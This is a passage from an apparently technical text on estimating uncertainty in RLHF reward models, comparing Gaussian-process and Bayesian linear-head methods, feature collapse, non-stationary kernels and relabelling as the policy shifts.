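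| Matrix | Diagonal entries | Standard deviation of one unit of politeness | Of one unit of the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted differences | 1 and 26 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Unweighted differences | 1 and 101 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Single embeddings | 5001 and 51 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

With single embeddings, the effect of politeness looks almost certain, so an optimiser could make responses ever more polite with hardly any penalty. Dropping the weights is the safer of the two shortcuts because it leaves the prior variance intact in directions the comparisons never tested.

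The theory of learning from comparisons also uses differences. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the fitted weights when the true reward is linear. They measure the error with the average of δδᵀ, so the bound does not limit errors in directions where the compared responses never differed.

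Even when H is built from feature differences, choosing between two responses still requires the variance of the difference in their rewards. With the weighted matrix in the table, the responses at (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5) each have a standard deviation of 5.0, almost all of it from the politeness they share. Their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.20. *RewardUQ* computes an interval for each response separately and takes the largest and smallest margins between the two intervals. With intervals of one standard deviation, this gives a range of about ±10 around the predicted difference. The correct calculation is easy with a linear head, because the covariance, z₁ᵀH⁻¹z₂, takes no more computation than another variance.

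### Features from the rest of the network

The linear head treats the embedding as known and the final layer as the only source of uncertainty. Fine-tuning usually changes earlier layers too, and comparisons can leave those weights uncertain. The linearised Laplace approximation includes them by replacing the network with a straight-line approximation around its fitted weights θ̂:

r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ̂) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ̂)

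Here g(x) is the gradient of the reward with respect to all the weights considered. The reward is again linear in uncertain weights, so the results above still hold with g in place of z, and the variance is gᵀH⁻¹g. If only the final layer is considered, the gradient is the embedding, which gives the linear head as a special case.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a reward model fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this reduces the trainable numbers from 16.8 million to 65,536. H for those 65,536 numbers would still have 4.3 billion entries and take up 34 gigabytes, so the paper uses Laplace-LoRA, which further approximates each layer's part of H by building it from much smaller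 matrices (a Kronecker-factored approximation).

Gradient features can distinguish responses that the final embedding does not, because the gradients for earlier layers depend on what those layers computed. But the approximation is only valid near the fitted weights, and it still leaves out errors that no nearby weights could correct.

### What each method costs

A linear head takes relatively little memory and computation because its kernel matrix has rank at most D, the number of features. The D × D matrix H holds all the information in the data exactly. With 4,096 features, H takes 134 megabytes, while the kernel matrix for 300,000 comparisons takes 720 gigabytes. The developer inverts H once, and each variance then takes about D² operations.

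A squared exponential kernel on the same embeddings has no such exact shortcut, but inducing points offer an approximate one. The method summarises the data with m artificial inputs, usually far fewer than n, and computes predictions from the function's values at those inputs. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, needed only ten inducing points for a set of photographs in ten classes. Adding the Gaussian process made training 3% slower.

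Vecchia approximations use the real data but let each value depend directly on only a few others, usually its nearest neighbours. They extend the geostatistical practice of kriging from the closest wells. This works when nearby measurements make distant ones redundant, which is less likely with embeddings when the distances between them are all about equal, as they can be. Inducing points capture broad patterns well and Vecchia approximations capture local detail, so *Vecchia-Inducing-Points Full-Scale Approximations for Gaussian Processes* (2025) combines them by applying a Vecchia approximation to the residual that the inducing points don't capture.

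| Method | Preparation | Operations per variance | With 300,000 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact kriging | n³/6 | n²/2 | 45 billion |
| Linear head, D = 4,096 | nD² | D² | 17 million |
| Inducing points, m = 1,000 | nm² | m² | 1 million |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 30 | search index | k³/6 | 4,500 |

The operation counts for the three methods other than the linear head exclude computing distances between embeddings. Each distance takes about D operations, so a thousand inducing points take about 4 million. For nearest neighbours, the search usually takes more computation than the kriging.

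*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) shows that a nonlinear kernel is practical at this scale by attaching a Gaussian process to the activations of LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with 3,072 features per layer. For each chosen layer, the method collects about 12 million activations from encyclopedia text and stores representative ones, 100,000 in one test. Each query uses only the nearest stored activations. The resulting variance depends on distance from the encyclopedia text, so a reward model would need stored activations from its own preference data.

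A third option replaces the nonlinear kernel with a linear head on random features, such as cosines of random combinations of the embedding. The spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), developed for classifiers, does this. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives its variance as φᵀ(ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹φ, where φ is the vector of random features and Ψ summarises those of the training data. This is the earlier formula zᵀH⁻¹z with φ in place of z and λ = 1.

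The drawback of a head with finitely many features is that it has only finitely many weights to learn, and once the data determine them all, its variance is small everywhere. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-dimensional function with a gap in the data. The random-feature model had wide intervals in the gap when trained on 1,000 points, but with a million points, none of them in the gap, its intervals there were as narrow as those near the data. The inducing-point model had similar intervals in the gap with both amounts of data.

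### A reward that levels off

The same property creates a blind spot in a linear head. Suppose the embedding has two features and

H = diag(100, 1)

With λ = 1, this would result from about 460 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. The variance is 1/1 for a response at (0, 1) and 9/100 for a response at (3, 0), so their standard deviations are 1 and 0.3.

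Suppose the first feature measures how much detail an answer contains, and all the training responses lie between 0 and 1 on it. The learned slope is 0.8, which is correct in that range. Beyond that range, the true reward rises a little more with detail and then levels off at 1. For the response at (3, 0), the head gives a reward of 2.4 ± 0.3, but the true value is 1, which is 4.7 standard deviations lower.

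| First feature | Predicted reward | True reward | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 8.0 ± 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 24.0 ± 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |

The prediction and the standard deviation grow in a fixed ratio of 8 to 1. Subtracting a penalty of κ standard deviations leaves a score of (0.8 − 0.1κ) per unit of detail, so adding detail still raises the score whenever κ is below 8. More comparisons between 0 and 1 make the problem worse, and a hundred times as many would raise the ratio to about 80.

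A penalty can replace a good choice with a bad one. Suppose the second feature has a learned slope of 1.8, and this slope is correct. A response at (1, 1) then has a predicted and true reward of 2.6, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Without a penalty, best-of-N picks it over the overlong response at (3, 0). With a penalty of two standard deviations, the response at (1, 1) scores 0.6 and the overlong one scores 1.8, so best-of-N picks the overlong one, whose true reward is 1.

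As with the linear kernels in Bayesian optimisation, the variance leaves out any part of the true reward that isn't linear in the embedding. Assuming an infinitely wide network, Zhang and colleagues bound the error of the predicted reward by a multiple of √(zᵀM⁻¹z) plus a constant that covers this nonlinear part. The constant is the same for every response, so they drop it when comparing uncertainties, and the comparison cannot identify the responses for which the nonlinear part is large.

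A squared exponential kernel would do better here. With a length scale of 1, the response at (3, 0) lies two length scales beyond the data, so its predicted variance is almost as large as the prior variance. Many language models also normalise their embeddings to a roughly fixed length, which limits how far the prediction can grow, though the limit can be loose. If 4,096 features typically have size 1, the embedding has length 64, and a single feature could reach 64 if the others shrank. Another simple safeguard is to record the range of θᵀz in the training data and flag any response that scores far outside it.

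### Training the features and the Gaussian process together

So far the features have come from a network trained for another purpose, or trained first and then frozen. Deep kernel learning trains them together with the Gaussian process. It passes each input through a neural network g and applies an ordinary kernel to the outputs:

k(x, x′) = k₀(g(x), g(x′))

The network's weights become parameters of the kernel, and the analyst chooses them by maximising the probability of the observed data (the marginal likelihood). This criterion usually guards against overfitting when there are two or three parameters, but it may not when a network adds thousands or millions.

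In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found that the protection could fail. On a one-dimensional problem with 200 points, a deep kernel gave a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly. The same network overfitted less when trained in the ordinary way on squared error. On several regression datasets, the deep kernels had much higher marginal likelihoods than a standard Gaussian process but often predicted new data worse.

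Using a small random batch of data for each training step reduced the overfitting, so Ober and colleagues tested larger batches. On CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class set of photographs, they raised the batch size from 100 to 500. When they trained a pretrained network together with the Gaussian process, the average log-likelihood of test labels fell from −1.13 to −1.45. When they froze the network, the log-likelihood rose slightly, from −1.14 to −1.07. Accuracy stayed at about 79% throughout, so joint training with the larger batch made the predicted probabilities worse but barely changed which labels the model chose.

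They explained the overfitting using the two main terms of the marginal likelihood. Once the prior variance s² is set to its best value, the data-fit term equals −n/2 for every kernel. Kernels then differ only in the complexity penalty, and a flexible network can reduce that penalty by making all the inputs highly correlated. In the one-dimensional example, the fitted correlations were close to 1 across the whole range.

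Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, who include the originators of the method's name, replied that this overlooks a second data-fit term. The best s² depends on the data and on the rest of the kernel. Substituting it leaves

(n/2) log[yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂²I)⁻¹y / n] + ½ log|K̂ + σ̂²I|

to minimise, where K̂ and σ̂² are the kernel matrix and noise variance divided by s². If only the second term mattered, they argue, even an ordinary kernel would always end up with an enormous length scale.

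Two noise-free measurements with correlation ρ illustrate the effect of the extra term. If their values are 1 and −1, the expression equals ½ log[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)], so raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the log marginal likelihood by 1.47. If both values are 1, the sign reverses and the same change raises it by 1.47. The marginal likelihood therefore favours correlation between points whose values agree. Wilson and colleagues are right that it doesn't favour correlation everywhere, but a flexible network can still overfit by placing points with similar values close together, even if they agree only by chance. The reply contains no new experiments, and it accepts that the marginal likelihood can favour models that predict badly.

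Both papers describe ways to avoid the problem. Ober and colleagues averaged over many settings of the network's weights, which removed the overfitting in the one-dimensional example and improved most results on images. Wilson and colleagues list several alternatives, including pretraining the network and then freezing it, as is done for the usual Bayesian linear head on a reward model. The head's variance then depends on whether the frozen features suit the task. *RewardUQ* found that heads on frozen embeddings did much better when the base model was already a reward model.

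### Feature collapse

A network can also map two very different inputs to the same embedding, which is called feature collapse, whether or not its training involved a Gaussian process. Suppose a reward model for mathematics recognises the layout of a finished proof but ignores whether the steps follow. A valid proof and an invalid one with the same layout then have almost the same embedding. A Gaussian process with any kernel on that embedding predicts nearly the same reward for both, with the same small variance, and collecting more valid proofs lowers the variance for both.

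Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain that ordinary training can cause collapse because a network can improve its training score by discarding information. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out a further cause in deep kernel learning. The determinant in the complexity penalty shrinks when the features line up, which favours a network that squeezes its inputs onto a line.

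The standard remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. The formal requirement, called a bi-Lipschitz condition, is that for some positive constants L₁ and L₂

L₁|x − x′| ≤ |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L₂|x − x′|

The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper limit prevents small changes in the input from causing large jumps. Networks built from residual blocks, each of which adds a correction h(x) to its input x, can meet both limits. Suppose h maps any two inputs to points at most c times as far apart, where c is below 1. By the triangle inequality, the block's outputs are then at least 1 − c times as far apart as its inputs. Spectral normalisation enforces the bound on h by rescaling each weight matrix according to its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

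van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 and checking whether the uncertainty was higher for photographs of house numbers. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. A value of 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Network | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel | VGG-19, no constraint | 0.498 |
| The same deep kernel | Wide residual network, constrained | 0.959 |
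| DUE, a simpler deep kernel | Wide residual network, constrained | 0.958 |
| SNGP | Wide residual network, constrained | 0.940 |
| Ordinary classifier | Wide residual network, no constraint | 0.932 |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | Wide residual networks | 0.967 |

The increase from 0.498 to 0.959 overstates the effect of the constraint, because the type of network also changed. An ordinary residual network, with neither a constraint nor a Gaussian process, reached 0.932.

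The regression evidence for DUE is more relevant to reward models. Using data on about 750 infants, DUE predicted how much each would benefit from a treatment and referred the most uncertain cases to an expert. It measured uncertainty as the variance of the difference between the treated and untreated outcomes. Referring the most uncertain 10% of cases left an error of 0.48, compared with 0.91 when 10% were referred at random.

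Distance preservation has a weaker theoretical basis than these results suggest. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prove that no map from a space to one of lower dimension can be bi-Lipschitz. Image classifiers and language models both reduce dimension. A text of 1,000 tokens enters a model of width 4,096 as about 4 million numbers, and the reward model's final embedding has 4,096. The theorem covers continuous inputs, so it doesn't prove that two actual texts must get nearly the same embedding, but it rules out a general guarantee that embeddings preserve distance.

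Practitioners also set the bound c too high for the argument about residual blocks to apply. DUE used 3, and *probly* (2026), a software toolkit, runs SNGP with 6. Even a bound of 0.5 would guarantee little in a deep network, since twenty blocks could together shrink a distance a millionfold. Smith and colleagues explain the method's success with images differently. Under certain conditions, the constraint preserves differences in coarse structure, which survive when the network reduces the image's resolution. Text has no obvious equivalent of this coarse structure.

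Text also lacks a natural distance for a network to preserve. Adding the word "not" to an answer reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it changes every word. A network that preserved distances between token sequences would therefore keep contradictory answers close together and separate paraphrases. Postels and colleagues raise the same problem for high-dimensional data in general.

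They also tested whether the uncertainty from such methods increases with a model's errors as images are gradually corrupted. The methods detected unfamiliar images well, but their uncertainty tracked errors poorly in this test. Reward optimisation also moves responses gradually away from the training data, so this result matters more for reward models than the methods' success at telling photographs of animals from house numbers.

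Later assessments differ. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) concluded that no earlier method based on distance or density in feature space was competitive with ensembles. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says that SNGP matches ensembles with about as much computation as a single model, but misses the uncertainty between very different solutions that fit the data. The remedy is still used, for example to constrain the deep kernels in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026).

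Rescaling a pretrained language model's weights to meet the constraint would change what the model computes, so a developer would normally constrain only new layers placed on top of the embedding. These layers can preserve the distances that remain in the embedding, but they cannot restore a distinction the language model has already lost.

A developer can search for such losses. Smith and colleagues' procedure starts from one input and repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that leaves the embedding unchanged to first order. After n steps of length ε, the input has moved about nε, but the embedding has moved only about nε². For text, each step would have to be a word edit that changes the meaning as much as possible and the embedding as little as possible. If human judges rate the original and edited texts very differently, the developer has found an error that can't be detected from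 any variance computed from that embedding.

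## When the function, the noise or the policy changes

So far, one kernel has described the reward or value function at every input, and the function has stayed the same while the data came in. Neither assumption is safe while a language model is in training. Researchers use the word non-stationarity for at least four ways in which they can fail:

| What changes | Example | Ordinary kriging |
|---|---|---|
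| The function's roughness | One wrong digit ruins a maths answer, but a story can change a lot and stay as good | Fails, because one length scale has to serve every region |
| The noise | Raters agree about facts and disagree about jokes | Copes if the analyst knows the noise variances |
| The policy | Training makes answers longer than any that annotators compared | Copes if the kernel still holds for the new answers |
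| The target | A state's value changes because the policy now acts differently afterwards | Fails unless time is one of the inputs |

Matheron designed kriging to predict values at unmeasured points, so of these changes it is best suited to a policy that moves away from the labelled data. It can also handle noise that differs between measurements, because each measurement can have its own noise variance on the diagonal of the kernel matrix. A function that is rougher in some regions than in others violates the stationarity assumption, and a function that changes over time makes old measurements out of date. These changes can also occur together. For example, if a policy moves into a region where the reward is rougher, the kriging variance rises too slowly with distance from the data.

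### One length scale for two regions

Suppose the true reward has a prior variance of 1 everywhere but a length scale of 0.2 in one region, while a fit to all the data gives a length scale of 1. Within that region, we predict the reward at a target point from a single noise-free measurement 0.5 away. With a squared exponential kernel, the fitted correlation is exp(−0.5²/2) = 0.88, so the model gives a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.88²) = 0.47. The true correlation is exp(−0.5²/(2 × 0.2²)) = 0.04, so the correct standard deviation is about 1.0. The fitted model reduces the prior variance by 78% using a measurement that contains almost no information about the target.

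The prediction suffers too, because the model gives the measurement a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.04. The variance of its error is 0.88² − 2 × 0.88 × 0.04 + 1 = 1.70, a standard deviation of 1.30. Ignoring the measurement would have been better. The same calculation at other distances gives:

| Distance to the measurement | Model's standard deviation | Correct standard deviation | Actual error of the model's prediction | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
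|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 95% |

The variance is most misleading close to the data. A developer who flags only high-variance responses would catch those at distance 2 but miss those at distance 0.1, where the actual error is almost five times the model's standard deviation.

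### The geostatisticians' criticism

Once the kernel is fixed, the kriging variance does not depend on the measured values, and geostatisticians have argued for decades about how much this matters. In a 1989 paper on trend models, Journel and Rossi called the variance "but a variogram-model dependent ranking of data configurations" and generally not a measure of local accuracy. Goovaerts agreed in a 1998 mailing-list message, *Pierre Goovaerts on Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*. He wrote that using the variance to measure reliability assumes that errors are equally variable whatever the measured values, which is rarely true because the local variance of the data usually changes across the study area. He also saw little value in using it to guide new sampling, since it only points to places with few samples, which can be found without geostatistics.

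That last complaint is weaker for a reward model. A geologist can see the gaps in a drilling map, but nobody can see them in an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, so even a ranking of data layouts is useful. The rest of the criticism applies in full. The variance may not show which predictions are least accurate among responses in well-sampled regions.

da Rocha and Yamamoto (2000), in *Comparison Between Kriging Variance and Interpolation Variance as Uncertainty Measurements*, tested the criticism on data from an iron mine in Brazil. They predicted each of 6,884 samples from its neighbours and found no correlation between the kriging standard deviation and the actual error. The drillholes lay on a regular grid, however, so most samples had similarly placed neighbours and the kriging standard deviation hardly varied. It had little chance of correlating with anything.

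Their alternative, the interpolation variance, uses the kriging weights to average the squared differences between the neighbouring values and the prediction:

Σ λᵢ(yᵢ − f̂)²

The interpolation variance is large where neighbouring values differ, and it correlated with the errors, but it was usually too small. Nominal 95% intervals based on it contained 61% of the iron grades and 65% of the silica grades, compared with 82% for both when based on the kriging variance. A worse defect for a reward model is that it can't detect extrapolation. If the nearest labelled responses all have a rating of 8, the interpolation variance is zero however far away they are.

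### Three remedies and a defence

Goovaerts describes three remedies. One is to rescale the variogram at each location so that its sill equals the variance of the nearby data. This leaves the kriging weights and predictions unchanged but makes the kriging variance larger where the data vary more. It would not help in the example above, where the sill is already correct and the length scale is wrong.

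The analyst can also transform the data. If high grades vary more than low ones, taking logarithms may even out the spread. But when the prediction is transformed back, an error in the variance distorts it. If simple kriging of the logarithms gives a prediction y* with variance V, the unbiased prediction on the original scale is exp(y* + V/2). When y* is 1, raising V from 1 to 2 raises that prediction from 4.5 to 7.4.

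The remaining remedy is conditional simulation, which generates many possible functions that all match the measurements. The spread of, say, 100 simulated values at a point then measures the uncertainty there. The geostatistician Edzer Pebesma objected that this achieves nothing if the simulations are Gaussian, because with enough of them their mean and variance at each point equal the kriging mean and variance. He is right about single points, but simulation can still help with questions about many points at once, such as which of N candidates is best, or with a model that isn't Gaussian.

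Pebesma also defended the kriging variance, as he and Heuvelink had done in *Is the ordinary kriging variance a proper measure of interpolation error?* (2002). He considered it a perfect measure of estimation uncertainty as long as a stationary model represents the data well. Under a correct Gaussian model, the size of the errors doesn't depend on the measured values, so leaving those values out of the formula loses no information. The disagreement is therefore about how often such a model fits the data.

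A model can fit well on average and still be wrong at individual points. Li, Milne and Webster (2015), in *Distribution of kriging errors, the implications and how to communicate them*, mapped soil salinity from 525 measurements in a field in China. When they left out each point in turn, the ratio of squared error to kriging variance averaged 0.993, close to the ideal value of 1. But the median ratio was 0.324, whereas Gaussian errors would give 0.455. Most predictions were closer than the variance implied, and a few were much further off. The variance typically understated the uncertainty for extreme observations, which is a concern when an optimiser searches for extreme scores.

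### Kernels whose length scale depends on position

A more direct solution is to let the length scale be a function ℓ(x) of the input. Simply inserting ℓ(x) into the squared exponential can produce an invalid kernel, one that implies negative variances. Gibbs derived a version that is always valid:

k(x, x′) = s² √(2ℓ(x)ℓ(x′) / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²)) · exp(−(x − x′)² / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²))

If ℓ is constant, the square root equals 1 and the kernel reduces to the ordinary squared exponential. For several inputs, *Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators* (2026) multiplies one such factor per input and models each length-scale function with another Gaussian process. Paciorek and Schervish replaced the length scale with a matrix that varies with position, so correlation can also fade faster in some directions than in others. They also allowed correlation functions other than the squared exponential.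 *On MCMC for variationally sparse Gaussian processes* (2021) uses their kernel with a Gaussian process prior on the logarithm of the length scale, which keeps the length scale positive. *Regression-based covariance functions for nonstationary spatial modeling* (2014) lets the variance and smoothness change with position too.

With the right ℓ(x), the Gibbs kernel gives the correct standard deviation of 1.0 in the example. But its square root makes the covariance drop sharply where the length scale changes quickly, which leaves the estimate uncertain there (*Anomaly Detection and Removal Using Non-Stationary Gaussian Processes*, 2015). Where the length scale changes from 1 to 0.2, the square root limits the correlation between even adjacent points on either side of the boundary to 0.62.

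This gets much worse in high dimensions because the factors multiply. If the length scales of ten inputs all change by this much, the correlation between adjacent points is 0.008. With 1,000 inputs, a 10% change in every length scale reduces it to 0.10. On a full embedding, near-duplicates would be almost uncorrelated wherever the length scales vary a little. A developer would have to restrict the variation to a few features or use a much smaller subspace.

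*A Unifying Perspective on Non-Stationary Kernels for Deeper Gaussian Processes* (Noack, Luo and Risser, 2023) compares a stationary kernel with three alternatives on a synthetic curve, US temperature records and X-ray measurements. The first alternative keeps the length scale fixed and lets the prior variance change with position. The second is a deep kernel, whose neural network can stretch some parts of the input space more than others. The third is a deep Gaussian process, which uses the output of one Gaussian process as the input to the next.

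The stationary kernel predicted surprisingly well and was by far the fastest to fit. But it gave similar variances throughout the synthetic curve, while both non-stationary kernels correctly gave smaller ones in the smooth middle stretch. The non-stationary kernels also did better on a score based on both the prediction and its variance, but they needed many more parameters. For the temperature and X-ray data, the stationary kernel had 3, the one with varying prior variance had 58 and the deep kernel had 186. The deep Gaussian process smoothed the synthetic curve too much and was not competitive on any dataset. An expert might get better results from it, because Noack and colleagues put in only as much effort as a practitioner reasonably might, which for the deep Gaussian process was already several days.

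All three datasets tested interpolation, and Noack and colleagues warn that extrapolation and non-stationary kernels are hard to combine. For example, one of their own kernels builds a varying prior variance from bell-shaped bumps centred on fixed points. Far from every centre, the bumps fade to zero and so does the prior variance. Unless the analyst adds a constant, such a model would assign almost no uncertainty to its predictions in places where it has no data.

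### Partitions and local models

An analyst can also split the input space and fit a separate stationary model to each part. The older practice of kriging from only the nearest measurements partly achieves this. According to ITRC's *build geospatial model*, an environmental guide, a local search neighbourhood makes stationarity easier to satisfy because the assumption only has to hold within each neighbourhood. But this improves the variance estimate only if the analyst also refits the kernel locally.

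*Bayesian Treed Vecchia Gaussian Process Emulation via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Ye and Ma, 2026) uses the data to decide how to divide the input space. A decision tree splits the space repeatedly, each time at a value of one input, and every final region gets its own mean, variance, length scales and nugget. A Vecchia approximation keeps the computation manageable in large regions. The method samples many plausible trees instead of relying on one.

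They applied it to a simulator of storm surges with seven inputs, such as a hurricane's speed and landfall location, and up to 50,649 simulated storms. With the larger training set, it had the smallest prediction error of the methods they compared. It also had the smallest error on synthetic functions with two and ten inputs. However, its intervals were too narrow for the ten-input function and the storm surges, so fitting local structure better did not make its variances reliable. Cuts along single inputs also suit embeddings poorly, because a distinction such as "maths or fiction" may not follow any one coordinate. For a reward model, cutting by known subject or task is simpler.

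### Noise that depends on the input

Using one noise variance for every region can also distort the model's posterior variance for the true reward. Suppose the prior variance of the reward is 1, and the noise variance is 0.1 for factual answers and 4 for jokes. With equal numbers of each, the pooled estimate of the noise variance is about 2.05. After ten ratings of one response, the correct posterior variance of its reward is 0.01 for a factual answer and 0.29 for a joke, but the pooled model gives 0.17 for both.

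Statisticians call noise that varies in this way heteroskedastic. The traditional model puts a second Gaussian process on the logarithm of the noise variance, which takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (Potter, Moran and colleagues, August 2026) replaces it with a simpler loop called HetNV. Each round fits a Gaussian process with the current noise variances and subtracts its predictions from the data to get residuals. It then takes the logarithm of each squared residual, adds 1.27 because the logarithm of a squared standard normal variable averages −1.27, and smooths the results over the input space. A small extra term stops residuals near zero from dominating. The smoothed curve gives the noise variances for the next round, and the loop usually settles within five rounds.

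Potter and colleagues compared HetNV with a model that has constant noise and with HetGP, an older method designed for repeated measurements at the same input. On a simulated surface with 2,500 points, the results for one of the three smoothness settings were:

| Method | Error of the predicted mean | 95% intervals that contain the observation | Correlation with the true standard deviation | Seconds |
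|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 0.105 | 97.6% | −0.01 | 5 |
| HetNV | 0.085 | 90.9% | 0.76 | 31 |
| HetGP | 0.059 | 68.0% | 0.65 | 164 |

The constant-noise model looks best calibrated here, even though its standard deviation is unrelated to the true one. HetNV identified the noisy areas and improved the mean by giving them less weight, but its intervals were slightly too narrow, partly because it treats its noise estimates as exact. On 10,000 points, it reduced the error of the mean by 23% to 30%. Potter and colleagues tested only one and two input dimensions and expect the smoothing step to need more structure in higher dimensions.

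They also warn that uneven noise and uneven roughness are hard to tell apart without repeated measurements, much like the two parts of a nugget. HetNV assumes a stationary function, so it would tend to treat scatter in the ratings of similar maths answers as noise. More ratings would then shrink its variance for the true reward towards zero, even if that reward changes with every digit.

Comparisons make it even harder to separate reward differences from noise, because they don't determine the units of reward. Even a thousand repeats of a comparison reveal only the ratio of the reward difference to the local noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise, culture and interface design among the things that affect human judgements. Where these make annotators erratic, a Bradley–Terry model with fixed noise underestimates reward differences. Numerical ratings of some of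 the same responses would help to separate reward differences from noise.

### A new region has no labels

All these methods learn a region's roughness or noise from labelled data in that region. *Joint Species Distribution Modeling of Percentage Cover Data with Exclusive Competition* (2021) notes that stationary models typically work well when a region has few samples, because the data contain too little information to infer anything more complicated. A policy that has moved to a new region is an extreme case, because that region has no labels.

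In an area without labels, the more flexible models rely on assumptions. If the logarithm of the length scale has a Gaussian process prior, the predicted logarithm returns to its prior mean. In a partitioned model, every part must contain a minimum number of measurements, so an unlabelled area belongs to a part that has data and takes on its kernel. If the reward is rougher in the unlabelled area than in the labelled one, the variance there is too small, as it is with a single length scale.

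Averaging over plausible length scales gives some protection. In the earlier example, suppose length scales of 0.2 and 1 are equally probable and the measured value is 1. Averaging then gives a standard deviation of 0.89 at distance 0.5, compared with 0.47 from the single fitted length scale and a correct value of 1.0. A cruder precaution is to give every unfamiliar response the shortest length scale found in any labelled region. This would flag some harmless responses, and it still fails if the function varies faster in the new region than in any labelled one.

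### Relabelling while the policy moves

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why more labels from the original policy don't solve the problem. With unlimited data, a reward model converges to the best approximation of human preferences on the responses it was trained on. Unless the model can represent those preferences exactly, the best approximation on the new policy's responses is different. For instance, a linear head fitted where the reward rises has the wrong slope where the reward levels off.

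Their remedy refits the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that the new policy would be likely to produce. The weight for a pair of responses a and b to a prompt is

[π_new(a) / π_old(a)] · [π_new(b) / π_old(b)]

In a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model, summaries from ordinary reinforcement learning beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. One reweighted refit raised the win rate to 71.4%, and two raised it to 73.6%. All three figures are averages over three runs.

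The weights may explain only a small part of the gain. They are ratios that vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 10²⁰ into 1.05. After each refit, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, changing the KL reference alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and adding one reweighted refit raised it to 68.6%.

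Reweighting also can't supply missing information. If only one old comparison in 10,000 resembles the new policy's output, a dataset of 300,000 contains about 30 useful ones, and the variance should reflect those 30. Collecting new labels is more dependable, although it takes time and money. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends repeated data collection for this shift, and *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model together.

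A developer can use kriging to estimate how many labels a new region needs. Suppose the policy has begun to produce two new kinds of response whose rewards are independent with variance 1, so the difference between them has variance 2. A comparison between evenly matched responses acts like a measurement of that difference with noise variance 4. Ten comparisons between the two kinds reduce the variance to 1/(1/2 + 10/4) = 0.33, and a hundred reduce it to 0.04. This assumes that responses of the same kind have nearly equal rewards. With a Bayesian linear head on fixed embeddings, adding one comparison takes only about D² operations. But if the developer also retrains the network that produces the embeddings, every old embedding changes and the developer has to rebuild the matrix H from all the comparisons.

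*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out that repeated relabelling creates a feedback loop, because the current policy generates the reward model's next training data. The loop tends to correct overestimates, since the policy learns to produce the overestimated responses and annotators then judge them. Underestimates can persist, because the policy learns not to produce those responses and so nobody labels them. Labelling some high-variance responses regardless of their predicted reward would help to find these underestimates.

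### Discounting old data when values drift

When the policy changes, a developer should give old returns less weight, because they depend on what the earlier policy did after the state being valued. Old comparisons between two responses remain valid as long as people's standards stay the same, so they should keep their full weight.

The simplest approach is to discard the old value function. Ackermann and colleagues reset it whenever they switched to a new reward model. In their experiments, refitting the reward model every 100,000 training samples worked better than refitting it every 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect that frequent resets left the value function inaccurate for too much of the training. Discounting the old value function gradually would preserve some of what the agent had learned.

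One option is to treat each old return as a noisier measurement. If the value of a state drifts like a random walk with variance q per policy update, a return from t updates ago measures the present value with error variance σ² + qt, where σ² is the noise variance of a new return. With σ² = 0.1 and q = 0.01, a return from 100 updates ago has an error variance of 1.1 and should get about one eleventh of the weight of a new one.

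Putting these larger variances only on the diagonal wrongly treats the errors in old returns as independent, when they share the same drift. A thousand returns from 100 updates ago would then seem to give the present value with a variance of 1.1/1000 ≈ 0.001. Averaging them removes their independent noise but none of the drift since then, so the correct variance is about 1.0, and the calculated standard deviation would be about 30 times too small.

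Making time an input to the kernel avoids this mistake:

k(x, x′) · exp(−|t − t′| / T)

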